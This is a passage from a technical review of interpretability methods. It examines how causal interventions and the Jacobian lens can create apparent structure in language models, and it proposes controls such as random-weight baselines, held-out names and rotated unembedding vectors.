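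Their best evidence is a control in which they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers. They still found a direction in its hidden activations, and the effect was stronger than with the original weights. Random weights contain nothing the model learned about names, so finding such a direction does not show that the MLP learned to represent the order of the names. It shows only that an experimenter can control the model's answer by changing those activations.

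### Activations outside the natural range

In the three-neuron example, the swap sets h2 to 1, a value it never has on natural inputs. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies how often interventions produce activations that natural inputs do not.

Some divergence is almost unavoidable. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside. Only a box aligned with the swapped coordinates avoids this. The researchers also found divergence in language models with three common methods: adding a difference of means, replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions, and a version of DAS that learns the size of its subspace.

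Divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. For example, if those layers depend only on the sign of a coordinate, an unusual magnitude doesn't matter. Whether divergence is harmless also depends on the claim being tested, since a change that doesn't affect the final output may still alter the intermediate steps.

The three-neuron network shows that distance from natural activations alone is a poor way to detect a misleading swap. The better swap, of h3, gives (1, 0, 3), which is 1.41 away from the nearest natural activation. The misleading swap gives (2, 1, 1), which is only 1.22 away. All of the h3 swap's divergence involves h1, which does not affect the output.

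Grant and colleagues give an example in which divergence does mislead. A network adds up three neurons and answers "A" if the total is positive:

- u1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- u2 = max(0, b − 0.5)
- u3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The natural activations (a, b, c, d) are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. On these inputs, u1 or u2 detects class A, and u3 is always zero. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and changes the answer to "A", as intended. But u1 and u2 are zero and u3 is 0.5, so the entire effect comes from a neuron that no natural input activates.

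Such a change can also have side effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, a context signal above 0.75 turns the altered answer into a third class. Without the intervention, no signal below 1 can produce that class. A researcher who tested only signals below 0.75 would miss this side effect.

The proposed remedy is to add a penalty to DAS training. Each swapped activation is compared with the average of natural activations in which the algorithm's variables have the values the swap is supposed to produce. The penalty grows with the distance between the two.

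In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, training DAS on the penalty alone reduced divergence from 0.032 to 0.007. Divergence here is the average distance the swapped activations would have to move to match the natural distribution. Accuracy was 99.9%, compared with 99.7% for ordinary DAS, and the learned directions transferred better to classes left out of training.

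The penalty would fix the three-neuron example. When swapping from 3 into 1, the target is (3, 0, 3), and a swap along (1, 0, 1)/√2 reaches it exactly. But an average of natural activations may not behave like a natural activation. In the network with u1, u2 and u3, the average for class A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three neurons are zero at that average, so the network would not answer "A". Grant and colleagues acknowledge that reducing divergence doesn't guarantee that there are no hidden routes, and that they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

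### Maps that can match any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if any invertible function can replace the rotation that DAS learns. They prove that such a function can then match a network to any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always give different activations, at every layer.
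- At every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the function can act as a lookup table. After a swap, the coordinates contain the algorithm's variable from one input and everything else from the other. Because every input has its own activation, these coordinates can identify each combination. The inverse function can then send each combination to an activation that produces the algorithm's answer, so the function performs the computation that the researcher wanted to find in the network.

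These assumptions are fairly mild, so the theorem is a serious problem for any claim based only on the existence of a match. It doesn't imply that a researcher could learn the function from a limited number of examples, or that the function would work on new ones.

In practice, learned functions came surprisingly close. The researchers replaced the rotation with an invertible neural network and repeated the original DAS task with four objects. Accuracy with rotations fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the variables were available only in earlier layers. Accuracy with the more flexible maps was nearly perfect in every layer, so where the variables seemed to be depended on the choice of map. The flexible maps also achieved over 80% accuracy in a network with random weights. On the name task, they reached 100% in untrained Pythia language models, which can't do the task at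 all.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) accepts the theorem and grants that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map lets a researcher control the network. But it argues that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations. If a child compares shapes and facial expressions by judging whether each pair matches, we would expect the same method to work with arrows, whereas an arbitrary lookup table gives no reason to expect this.

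They see this as a partial argument for linear maps, which have helped predict how models respond to variations of a task. The argument is reasonable, but linearity is still a working assumption that needs testing. If a model stores a variable in a curved shape, a linear map may miss it.

### Linear maps can join unrelated features

Requiring the map to be linear doesn't remove the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) proves that an invertible linear map can connect two unrelated directions. One direction must separate the inputs into two groups that are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group, and the other must be able to change the output. Both directions can have a normal function in the model, unlike h1 and h2 in the three-neuron network.

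One experiment trained a map on a deliberately absurd rule, in which a male subject takes a singular verb and a female subject a plural one, as in "The man next to the counter is" but "The woman next to the counter are". Pythia-1B doesn't follow this rule, but a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates still found a swap that made the subject's gender strongly affect the verb. Plain rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect.

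The three-neuron network shows why the extra flexibility matters. If h1 is stored at half the scale, then h = (x/2, 0, x). When we swap from x = 3 into x = 1, no rotation in the plane of h1 and h2 can raise y above 2, because a rotation reads and writes along the same direction. A general linear map can use different directions for the two steps, so it can read the difference of 1 in h1 and add it to both h1 and h2. This gives (1.5, 1, 1) and y = 3. Whether a rotation can produce the full illusion therefore depends on the scale of h1.

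A more plausible case involved two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Rotations had failed to find a variable for carrying the one, but the more flexible map did. To check the result, Sutter and colleagues moved activations to many points in the learned two-dimensional space and recorded how the answer changed. Natural activations with and without a carry formed separate groups, but both lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. The answer changed by 10 only when an activation moved in a different direction, away from both groups. In subject-verb agreement, by contrast, activations for singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

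The two directions in the misleading cases are described as perpendicular, but this is weak evidence because the learned linear map can change the angle between them. The map doesn't change where the natural activations lie relative to the regions, so their position is better evidence.

Removing the learned two-dimensional space lowered Llama's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional spaces left it at 99.12% on average, with a variation of 0.13 points. The learned space may matter slightly, but Llama gets most additions right without it. Other components could be compensating for the loss, and Llama may represent the carry in another way.

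### Controls that separate discovery from creation

The simplest precaution is to swap in values from real inputs, as in the experiment on birth years, instead of adding an arbitrary amount. This keeps the coordinate along the chosen direction within its natural range, but the rest of the activation may not stay within its own. In the three-neuron network, the misleading swap gives v the coordinate it has for the input 3, but gives h2 a value that never occurs normally. Researchers should therefore check the parts that make up a direction and look for later neurons that become active only after the swap. These checks could still miss a link between gender and verb number, since a model uses both features on natural inputs.

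A second control is to repeat the whole search on a network with random weights. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, the most flexible map gave nearly perfect accuracy both before and throughout the training of Pythia-410M, so that accuracy is not evidence of what the model learned. Rotations approached perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose as the model's own performance improved. Randomising a single component, as Makelov and colleagues did with the MLP, tests a narrower claim about what that component learned.

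Held-out inputs help most when they differ from the training inputs in a way that matters. The flexible maps worked on new sentences containing familiar names but failed when the test names were all new, which suggests they had memorised something about the names. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. For example, the MLP direction in GPT-2 worked on new names and templates even though most of its effect depended on a disconnected part.

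Constraining the map before the search limits how much of the algorithm the map can supply. Starting with rotations is sensible, as long as researchers don't treat a failure as proof that the variable is absent. If only a more flexible map succeeds, they should also test the same map on a rule that the model plainly doesn't follow, such as choosing a verb's number by gender. In the addition experiment, Sutter and colleagues could use the carry to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which are unrelated to carrying a one.

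None of these four controls directly tests whether the model relies on the direction when nobody intervenes. Removing the direction or swapping the whole component that contains it can help answer that question. In GPT-2, the clearest warning came from swapping the whole MLP. That swap included everything the MLP normally does differently on the two inputs, yet it didn't weaken the right answer at all.

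## Are the layer bands and broadcast directions found with the J-lens in the model or in the measure?

A lens can show a structure that isn't in the model, just as an intervention can create an effect that the model does not normally have. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues report two structures in Claude Sonnet 4.5. First, the layers fall into early, middle and late bands, and only the middle band, from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth, contains the kind of concepts they call a workspace. Second, the model broadcasts J-lens vectors, which are the directions that on average make a word more likely. The next MLP block amplifies these vectors about ten times as much as random directions.

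Both findings depend on an averaged Jacobian and on a choice of length, so either could change if researchers measured differently.

### Three bands of layers

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens vectors of every pair of layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA works even if two layers represent the same words along different directions, because it compares the relationships between vectors instead of the vectors themselves. For each layer, we subtract the average vector and fill a table K with the inner product of every pair of tokens' vectors. Two layers with tables K and L then have

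CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

This is the cosine between the two tables. It is 1 if the tables are proportional, meaning the same words are similar in both layers, and close to 0 if the tables are unrelated.

In Sonnet 4.5, roughly the first third of the layers resemble one another, and a long middle block and a short late block follow. Gurnee and colleagues placed the workspace in the middle block because J-lens vectors near the output have to predict the next token and the first layer encodes little beyond the current token. They add that the change between blocks is more gradual in some models, and that plotting only 25 evenly spaced layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are.

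Four other statistics change at about the same depths:

| J-lens statistic | Early band | Middle band | Late band |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the top words include the model's next token | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| Excess kurtosis of the word scores | Near zero | High | Falls |
| How often nearby positions share a top word | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |
| Number of dimensions the J-lens vectors fill | Few | Most | Slightly more |

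Excess kurtosis is zero for a Gaussian distribution and high when a few words score far above the rest. It is low in the early band, so the scores there look like noise.

These measurements all use the same averaged Jacobian, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Gurnee and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They leave open whether the early layers contain no concepts that the model could put into words, or contain such concepts in a form that the J-lens cannot read.

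### The same analysis in Gemma

The LessWrong forum post on Gemma-4-31B mentioned earlier shows how much the CKA comparison depends on the units of the output. Its author estimates that the analysis is about 30% complete.

The layer bands disappeared when effects were measured by Euclidean length in the final residual stream. This length ignores the final normalisation, which shrinks some coordinates about 30 times more than others, so a few directions with little effect on the logits appear dominant.

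CKA magnifies such differences because it multiplies squared lengths. Suppose two layers each have 101 independent patterns of effect on the output and share only one. If all the patterns are equally strong, the CKA is about 0.01 (ignoring centring). If the shared pattern is 30 times as strong as the others, it contributes 30⁴ = 810,000 out of a total of 810,100, and the CKA rises to 0.9999, which makes the two layers look almost identical.

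Including the normalisation's scaling restored the three bands, with the early one ending at layer 25. Removing the eight largest coordinates gave nearly the same result. So the bands are not unique to Claude, and they remain after one sensible correction of the units.

The author then asked why Gemma's early layers resemble one another. Almost every leading direction in these layers adds a tiny amount to the logits of a huge number of tokens, many of which never occurred in the author's text sample. Euclidean length in the logits counts all tokens equally, so these tiny changes add up. Suppose one change raises the logits of 100,000 rare tokens by 1 each, and these tokens have a combined probability of 0.1%. Another change raises the logit of a single token, which has a probability of 50%, by 1. The first change has a squared Euclidean length 100,000 times larger, but in the pullback Fisher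 metric, which takes the tokens' probabilities into account, the second change's squared length is about 250 times larger.

For this reason, the author switched to a length derived from KL divergence. A few outliers dominated the KL divergence itself, so the author averaged its square root. This average has no simple solution like the SVD, but numerical searches from three starting points nearly always found the same directions. At layer 30, just after the early band, the leading direction shifted Gemma's writing between personal, rather British storytelling and business language.

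The author concludes that the early band in Gemma is spurious, a result of the wrong choice of length. The author conjectures that Claude's early band is spurious too, but could not test this because Anthropic has not released Claude's weights.

### What the Gemma result changes

The early band combines two claims, that the early layers' J-lens vectors form a distinct group and that the J-lens finds no meaningful concepts in those layers. The Gemma analysis undermines the first claim but does not contradict the second, since tiny effects on thousands of rare tokens are roughly what we would expect if the J-lens found no meaningful concepts.

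The statistics in the table also differ in how much they depend on the choice of measure. The number of dimensions uses Euclidean length, as CKA does, and kurtosis gives every token the same weight. But the two statistics about top words depend only on how the J-lens ranks the words. Rescaling the activation's coordinates does not change that ranking, which already includes the final normalisation, so a different choice of length would not change either statistic.

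They could still be wrong because averaging may cancel more of a push's effect when the push is made in an early layer. Early layers are far from the output, and the effect may vary more between contexts after passing through many layers. As described earlier, the R-lens found intermediate concepts at much earlier layers than the J-lens did in the same activations, which suggests that the J-lens misses some early content, at least in open models.

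### Mixing two words

To find out whether the model itself changes at the start of the middle band, researchers need a measurement that does not use the J-lens. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) proposed giving the model stimuli of graded strength to see whether its response grows smoothly or switches on at a threshold. Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of a global workspace in the brain, in which a stimulus enters the workspace through "ignition", a sudden, all-or-none amplification.

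Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test with words. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country, they replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two:

(1 − α) × embedding of B + α × embedding of A

They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and varied α from 0 to 1. At each layer, they measured how far the activation h had moved from its value for pure B, h_B, towards its value for pure A, h_A:

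share = (h − h_B)′(h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In the early layers, it rose roughly in proportion to α. From about layer 38 (on a scale of 0 to 100), it stayed near 0 until α reached some value, then jumped to near 1.

A balanced mixture gave a similar result. In the early layers, most trials had a share near 0.5. Halfway through the network, the part of the activation along J-lens vectors had settled on one country in most trials, while the rest often had not. Later in the middle band, both parts had usually settled.

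This is the best evidence that something in the model changes at about that depth, but the change is less sudden than the word "ignition" suggests. The range of α over which the share rises from 10% to 90% narrowed sharply between about layers 21 and 42, so much of the change came before layer 38.

A network could also produce a sharp switch without having a special layer. If every layer squared the odds of A against B, the range of α over which the switch happens would shrink from 0.80 to 0.50, 0.27 and 0.14 over three layers, and would keep shrinking after that. But in Sonnet 4.5, the switch was about equally sharp from layer 38 onwards. This levelling off is better evidence of a boundary than the sharpening, if the tested values of α were close enough together to reveal further shrinking.

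The share is independent of the J-lens but depends on the scale of each coordinate. It is a weighted average of each coordinate's progress from B to A, where the weight is the squared difference between h_A and h_B in that coordinate. A few coordinates with large differences could therefore make the whole activation seem to switch abruptly when only they do. Repeating the analysis with standardised activations would test this.

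The meaning of the boundary is also uncertain. The experiment shows when the model identifies which country it has read, but any model that has to recognise words before using them might do this, whether or not it has a workspace.

### Other measurements without the J-lens

Another check used arithmetic. In Claude Opus 4.5, the J-lens shows 21, then 42, then 49, the result of each step in (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. To replace 21 with another number, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations over many prompts in which the first step gave that number, subtracted the average for prompts in which it gave 21, and added the difference at one layer. They repeated this for 42 and 49.

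Replacing 21 changed the answer at around layer 71 but not much earlier or later. Replacing 42 worked at around layer 79, and replacing 49 only in the last few layers. These depths matched the J-lens readouts, although the averages did not use the lens.

The J-lens therefore seems to place these steps at the correct depths. But the first two depths lie well inside the middle band, so the experiment gives little evidence about where the band begins. A model might finish an easier intermediate step before layer 38.

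A calculation on the weights, which uses neither the J-lens nor any prompts, also gives some evidence of a change near the start of the middle band. Gurnee and colleagues passed the output directions of individual MLP neurons through the attention heads of the next layer and measured how much the resulting lengths varied between heads. The variation was moderately higher than for random directions near the start of the band but returned to normal soon afterwards, so the result does not support a difference that lasts through the whole band.

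### Models that repeat their layers

In an ordinary transformer, an early layer is also far from the output, so it is hard to tell whether the J-lens fails there because the layer is early or because it is far from the lens's target. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, studied two models that run the same layers several times. They varied the distance by fitting lenses to the ends of different repetitions.

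One of the models, Huginn, repeats a core of four layers 16 times, with two ordinary layers before the core and two after it. Wang and Reid first used four lenses, aimed at the ends of the 4th, 8th, 12th and 16th repetitions. Each lens could reliably read concepts only in the one or two repetitions before its target. When they asked the model for the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" ranked first at repetitions 2–3 with the first lens, 7 with the second, 10–11 with the third and 14–15 with the fourth. The band of readable layers moved with the target even though all four lenses read the same forward pass.

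The width of this band does seem to reflect the model. Huginn receives its encoded input again at every repetition. When Wang and Reid switched to the input from another prompt partway through, the old answer faded within about two repetitions, roughly the range of a lens. The model gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when the switch came at the 12th repetition.

They then fitted a lens for every repetition, so that no layer was more than one repetition from a target. With only four lenses, concepts had seemed to accumulate with depth. With the full set, the count of words related to the question was fairly flat through most of the core, at 31–44 per repetition, but it was only 5 in the first window and jumped to 92 in the layers after the core. So the gradual growth came from the layers' uneven distances to their targets, while the low count at the start and the jump at the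 end remained after they equalised those distances.

The other model, Ouro, runs all 48 of its layers four times. For a riddle about the currency of a boot-shaped country, lenses aimed at the end of each loop found "Italy" from the second loop onwards. A lens aimed at the final output found only punctuation throughout the first three loops, which might wrongly suggest that three-quarters of the computation contained no concepts.

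Ouro's training may make this failure worse than it would be in Claude. Ouro is trained to predict the next token directly from the activation at the end of every loop, and the next loop then has to encode the concepts again. The averaged Jacobian does not carry "Italy" across that boundary. Distance weakens a lens but does not necessarily erase every concept. In Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer, a lens spanning 39 layers still carried "Italy", even though its top word matched the model's prediction for only 2% of tokens.

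Ouro also had a middle band. In every loop, layers 24–40 contained more of the tracked words per layer than the other layers did (22.3 versus 16.6 in the last loop). But these layers are always the same distance from the end of their loop, so this comparison does not separate the effect of depth from the effect of that distance.

In Qwen, which has 64 layers, Wang and Reid found no unspoken related words before layer 20 and many between layers 24 and 48. Layer 24 is 37.5% of the way through the network, close to the 38% reported for Claude. However, the result depends on a cutoff, because a word counted only if its coefficient exceeded 5% of the activation's length. Wang and Reid attribute the zero count before layer 20 to small coefficients, not to which J-lens vectors the algorithm selected.

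An experiment on an open model could test whether the early layers really lack the concepts that the J-lens doesn't find there. Researchers could take two-step questions, estimate the direction of each unstated concept at every layer from averaged activations, without the J-lens, and then swap the concept at one layer at a time. If swaps changed the answer at layers well before those where the J-lens detects the concept, the lens would be missing content. If swaps began to work only where the J-lens begins to detect the concept, in several models whose middle bands start at different depths, that would be strong evidence that the boundary is in the model.

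### Why a J-lens vector might have high gain

The second structural claim is about what the next layer does with J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues fed one direction at a time into the next MLP block and measured the length of the output. They divided this by the median length for random directions and called the ratio the gain.

J-lens vectors had a gain of about 1 before the middle band. The gain rose to roughly 10 within the band and fell again in the last layers, while the directions along which individual MLP neurons write had a gain of about 1 throughout.

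Patrick Butlin and three other contributors to the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues point out that J-lens vectors may seem unusually influential in this comparison simply because the lens selects influential directions. A J-lens vector is by definition a direction with a large average effect on the output, and much of that effect passes through the next MLP block.

A small example shows how strong this selection can be. Suppose an MLP block responds to a single input direction, e. It multiplies the activation's coordinate along e by 10 and writes the result along another direction, o. Choose a random direction w just after the block. The direction before the block that increases the coordinate along w fastest is

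v = w + 10(w′o)e

The first term comes from the residual connection, which passes the activation around the block, and the second comes from the block. In 4,096 dimensions, w typically has a component of about 1/64 along both e and o. A random input direction therefore produces an output of length 10/64, or 0.16. The component of v along e is typically about 10/64, so its output is about 1.6 long. The gain of v is 9.9 after allowing for its slightly greater length.

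Tracing w back through the block gave a gain of almost 10, even though w was a random direction with no meaning. The same calculation gives each layer's J-lens vectors from the next layer's, except that the J-lens also averages over contexts.

Selection would not have this effect if the block amplified every direction equally, because every direction would then have a gain of 1. Real MLP blocks are uneven, so we should expect J-lens vectors to have a gain above 1, but we cannot tell from the theory how far above. The low gain in the early layers shows that being a J-lens vector does not guarantee a high gain. The gain may be low there because the early layers do not broadcast words, or because the average Jacobian is less accurate in those layers.

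The gain is also measured under artificial conditions, because the block receives one direction without the rest of an activation. Gurnee and colleagues note that the gain may differ in context and treat it as a first approximation. A long output may not matter to later layers, since its Euclidean length depends on the units.

### Features that were not chosen for their effect

SAE features offer a more independent test, because SAE training doesn't use their effect on the output. Gurnee and colleagues ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the J-space. They measured alignment by applying the J-lens to each feature's direction and calculating the kurtosis of the resulting word scores, which is high when the feature strongly favours a few words.

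The features in the top 1% had the highest gain, while those in the bottom half had a gain close to 1. Early in the middle band, the top features had a higher gain than the J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the J-lens only partly captures the directions the model uses.

Ranking features by kurtosis weakens the objection that selection explains everything, because kurtosis depends on the shape of the word scores, not their size. Doubling a feature's effect on every word would not move it up the ranking. But the ranking still uses the J-lens. If later layers barely pass a feature on, noise may dominate its scores and lower their kurtosis. Sorting the features by meaning instead, for example by separating concepts from punctuation and syntax, would avoid this dependence.

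A direction can also have high gain without broadcasting. In the example with e and o, all the gain came from a single route, so one neuron could have been responsible for it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked at individual neurons. They took equal numbers of SAE features from six levels of J-space alignment and found the feature that best matched each neuron's input weights. By chance, each level would supply the best match for 17% of neurons. The most aligned level supplied it for up to 42%, and the least aligned level for 6%.

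The neurons' output weights showed the same ordering, which is harder to attribute to the lens. A J-lens vector depends on what happens after its layer, so it does not force earlier neurons to write along it. Training could produce the match, since the gradients that update a neuron's output weights are themselves combinations of slopes of the logits, but the match would still be a real property of the trained weights. The match was strongest late in the middle band, where J-lens vectors are close to the unembedding vectors, so some of these neurons may only be preparing the next token.

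### Heads that copy J-lens vectors

Broadcasting to other positions in the text requires attention heads. Gurnee and colleagues selected the top 1% of heads in the middle band based on how much each head amplifies J-lens vectors and how well it keeps them distinct, so that a vector for "dog" does not end up similar to the one for "cat".

As a control, they applied one random rotation to all the J-lens vectors and repeated the search. The rotation preserves the vectors' lengths and the angles between them. The best heads for the rotated vectors did much worse on both criteria, so those lengths and angles alone do not explain the result.

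But the rotation also removes any relationship between the vectors and the model's weights, including the one the J-lens creates by selecting directions with large effects, so it does not test the selection objection. The researchers also did not apply this control to the tenfold MLP gain.

After the selected heads were removed, about 67% of the J-lens's top 25 words remained at the most affected layers, compared with 86% after removing random heads from the same layers. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. In the earlier test with implanted concepts, removing the selected heads lowered the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while removing random heads did not lower it.

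So these heads are important for moving the implanted concepts to the point where the model reports them. Butlin and his co-authors still find the evidence for a common broadcast system inconclusive, because the scores are averages and each head might carry only some J-lens vectors, or carry them inaccurately. They would be more convinced by heads that transmit most of the J-space faithfully.

### A better control for broadcasting

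The missing control for both MLP blocks and attention heads is to randomise the vectors before applying the Jacobian. Researchers could apply one random rotation Q to every unembedding vector u and compute J_ℓᵀQu instead of the J-lens vector J_ℓᵀu. The same averaged Jacobian would still select for downstream effects, but the new vectors would no longer correspond to words.

If the new vectors also had a gain of about 10 and matched as many neurons and heads, selection alone could explain the broadcasting result. If they scored much lower than the real J-lens vectors, the model would be treating directions associated with words specially. The calculation needs only the weights and the Jacobians already computed, so anyone with an open model and a fitted J-lens could run it.
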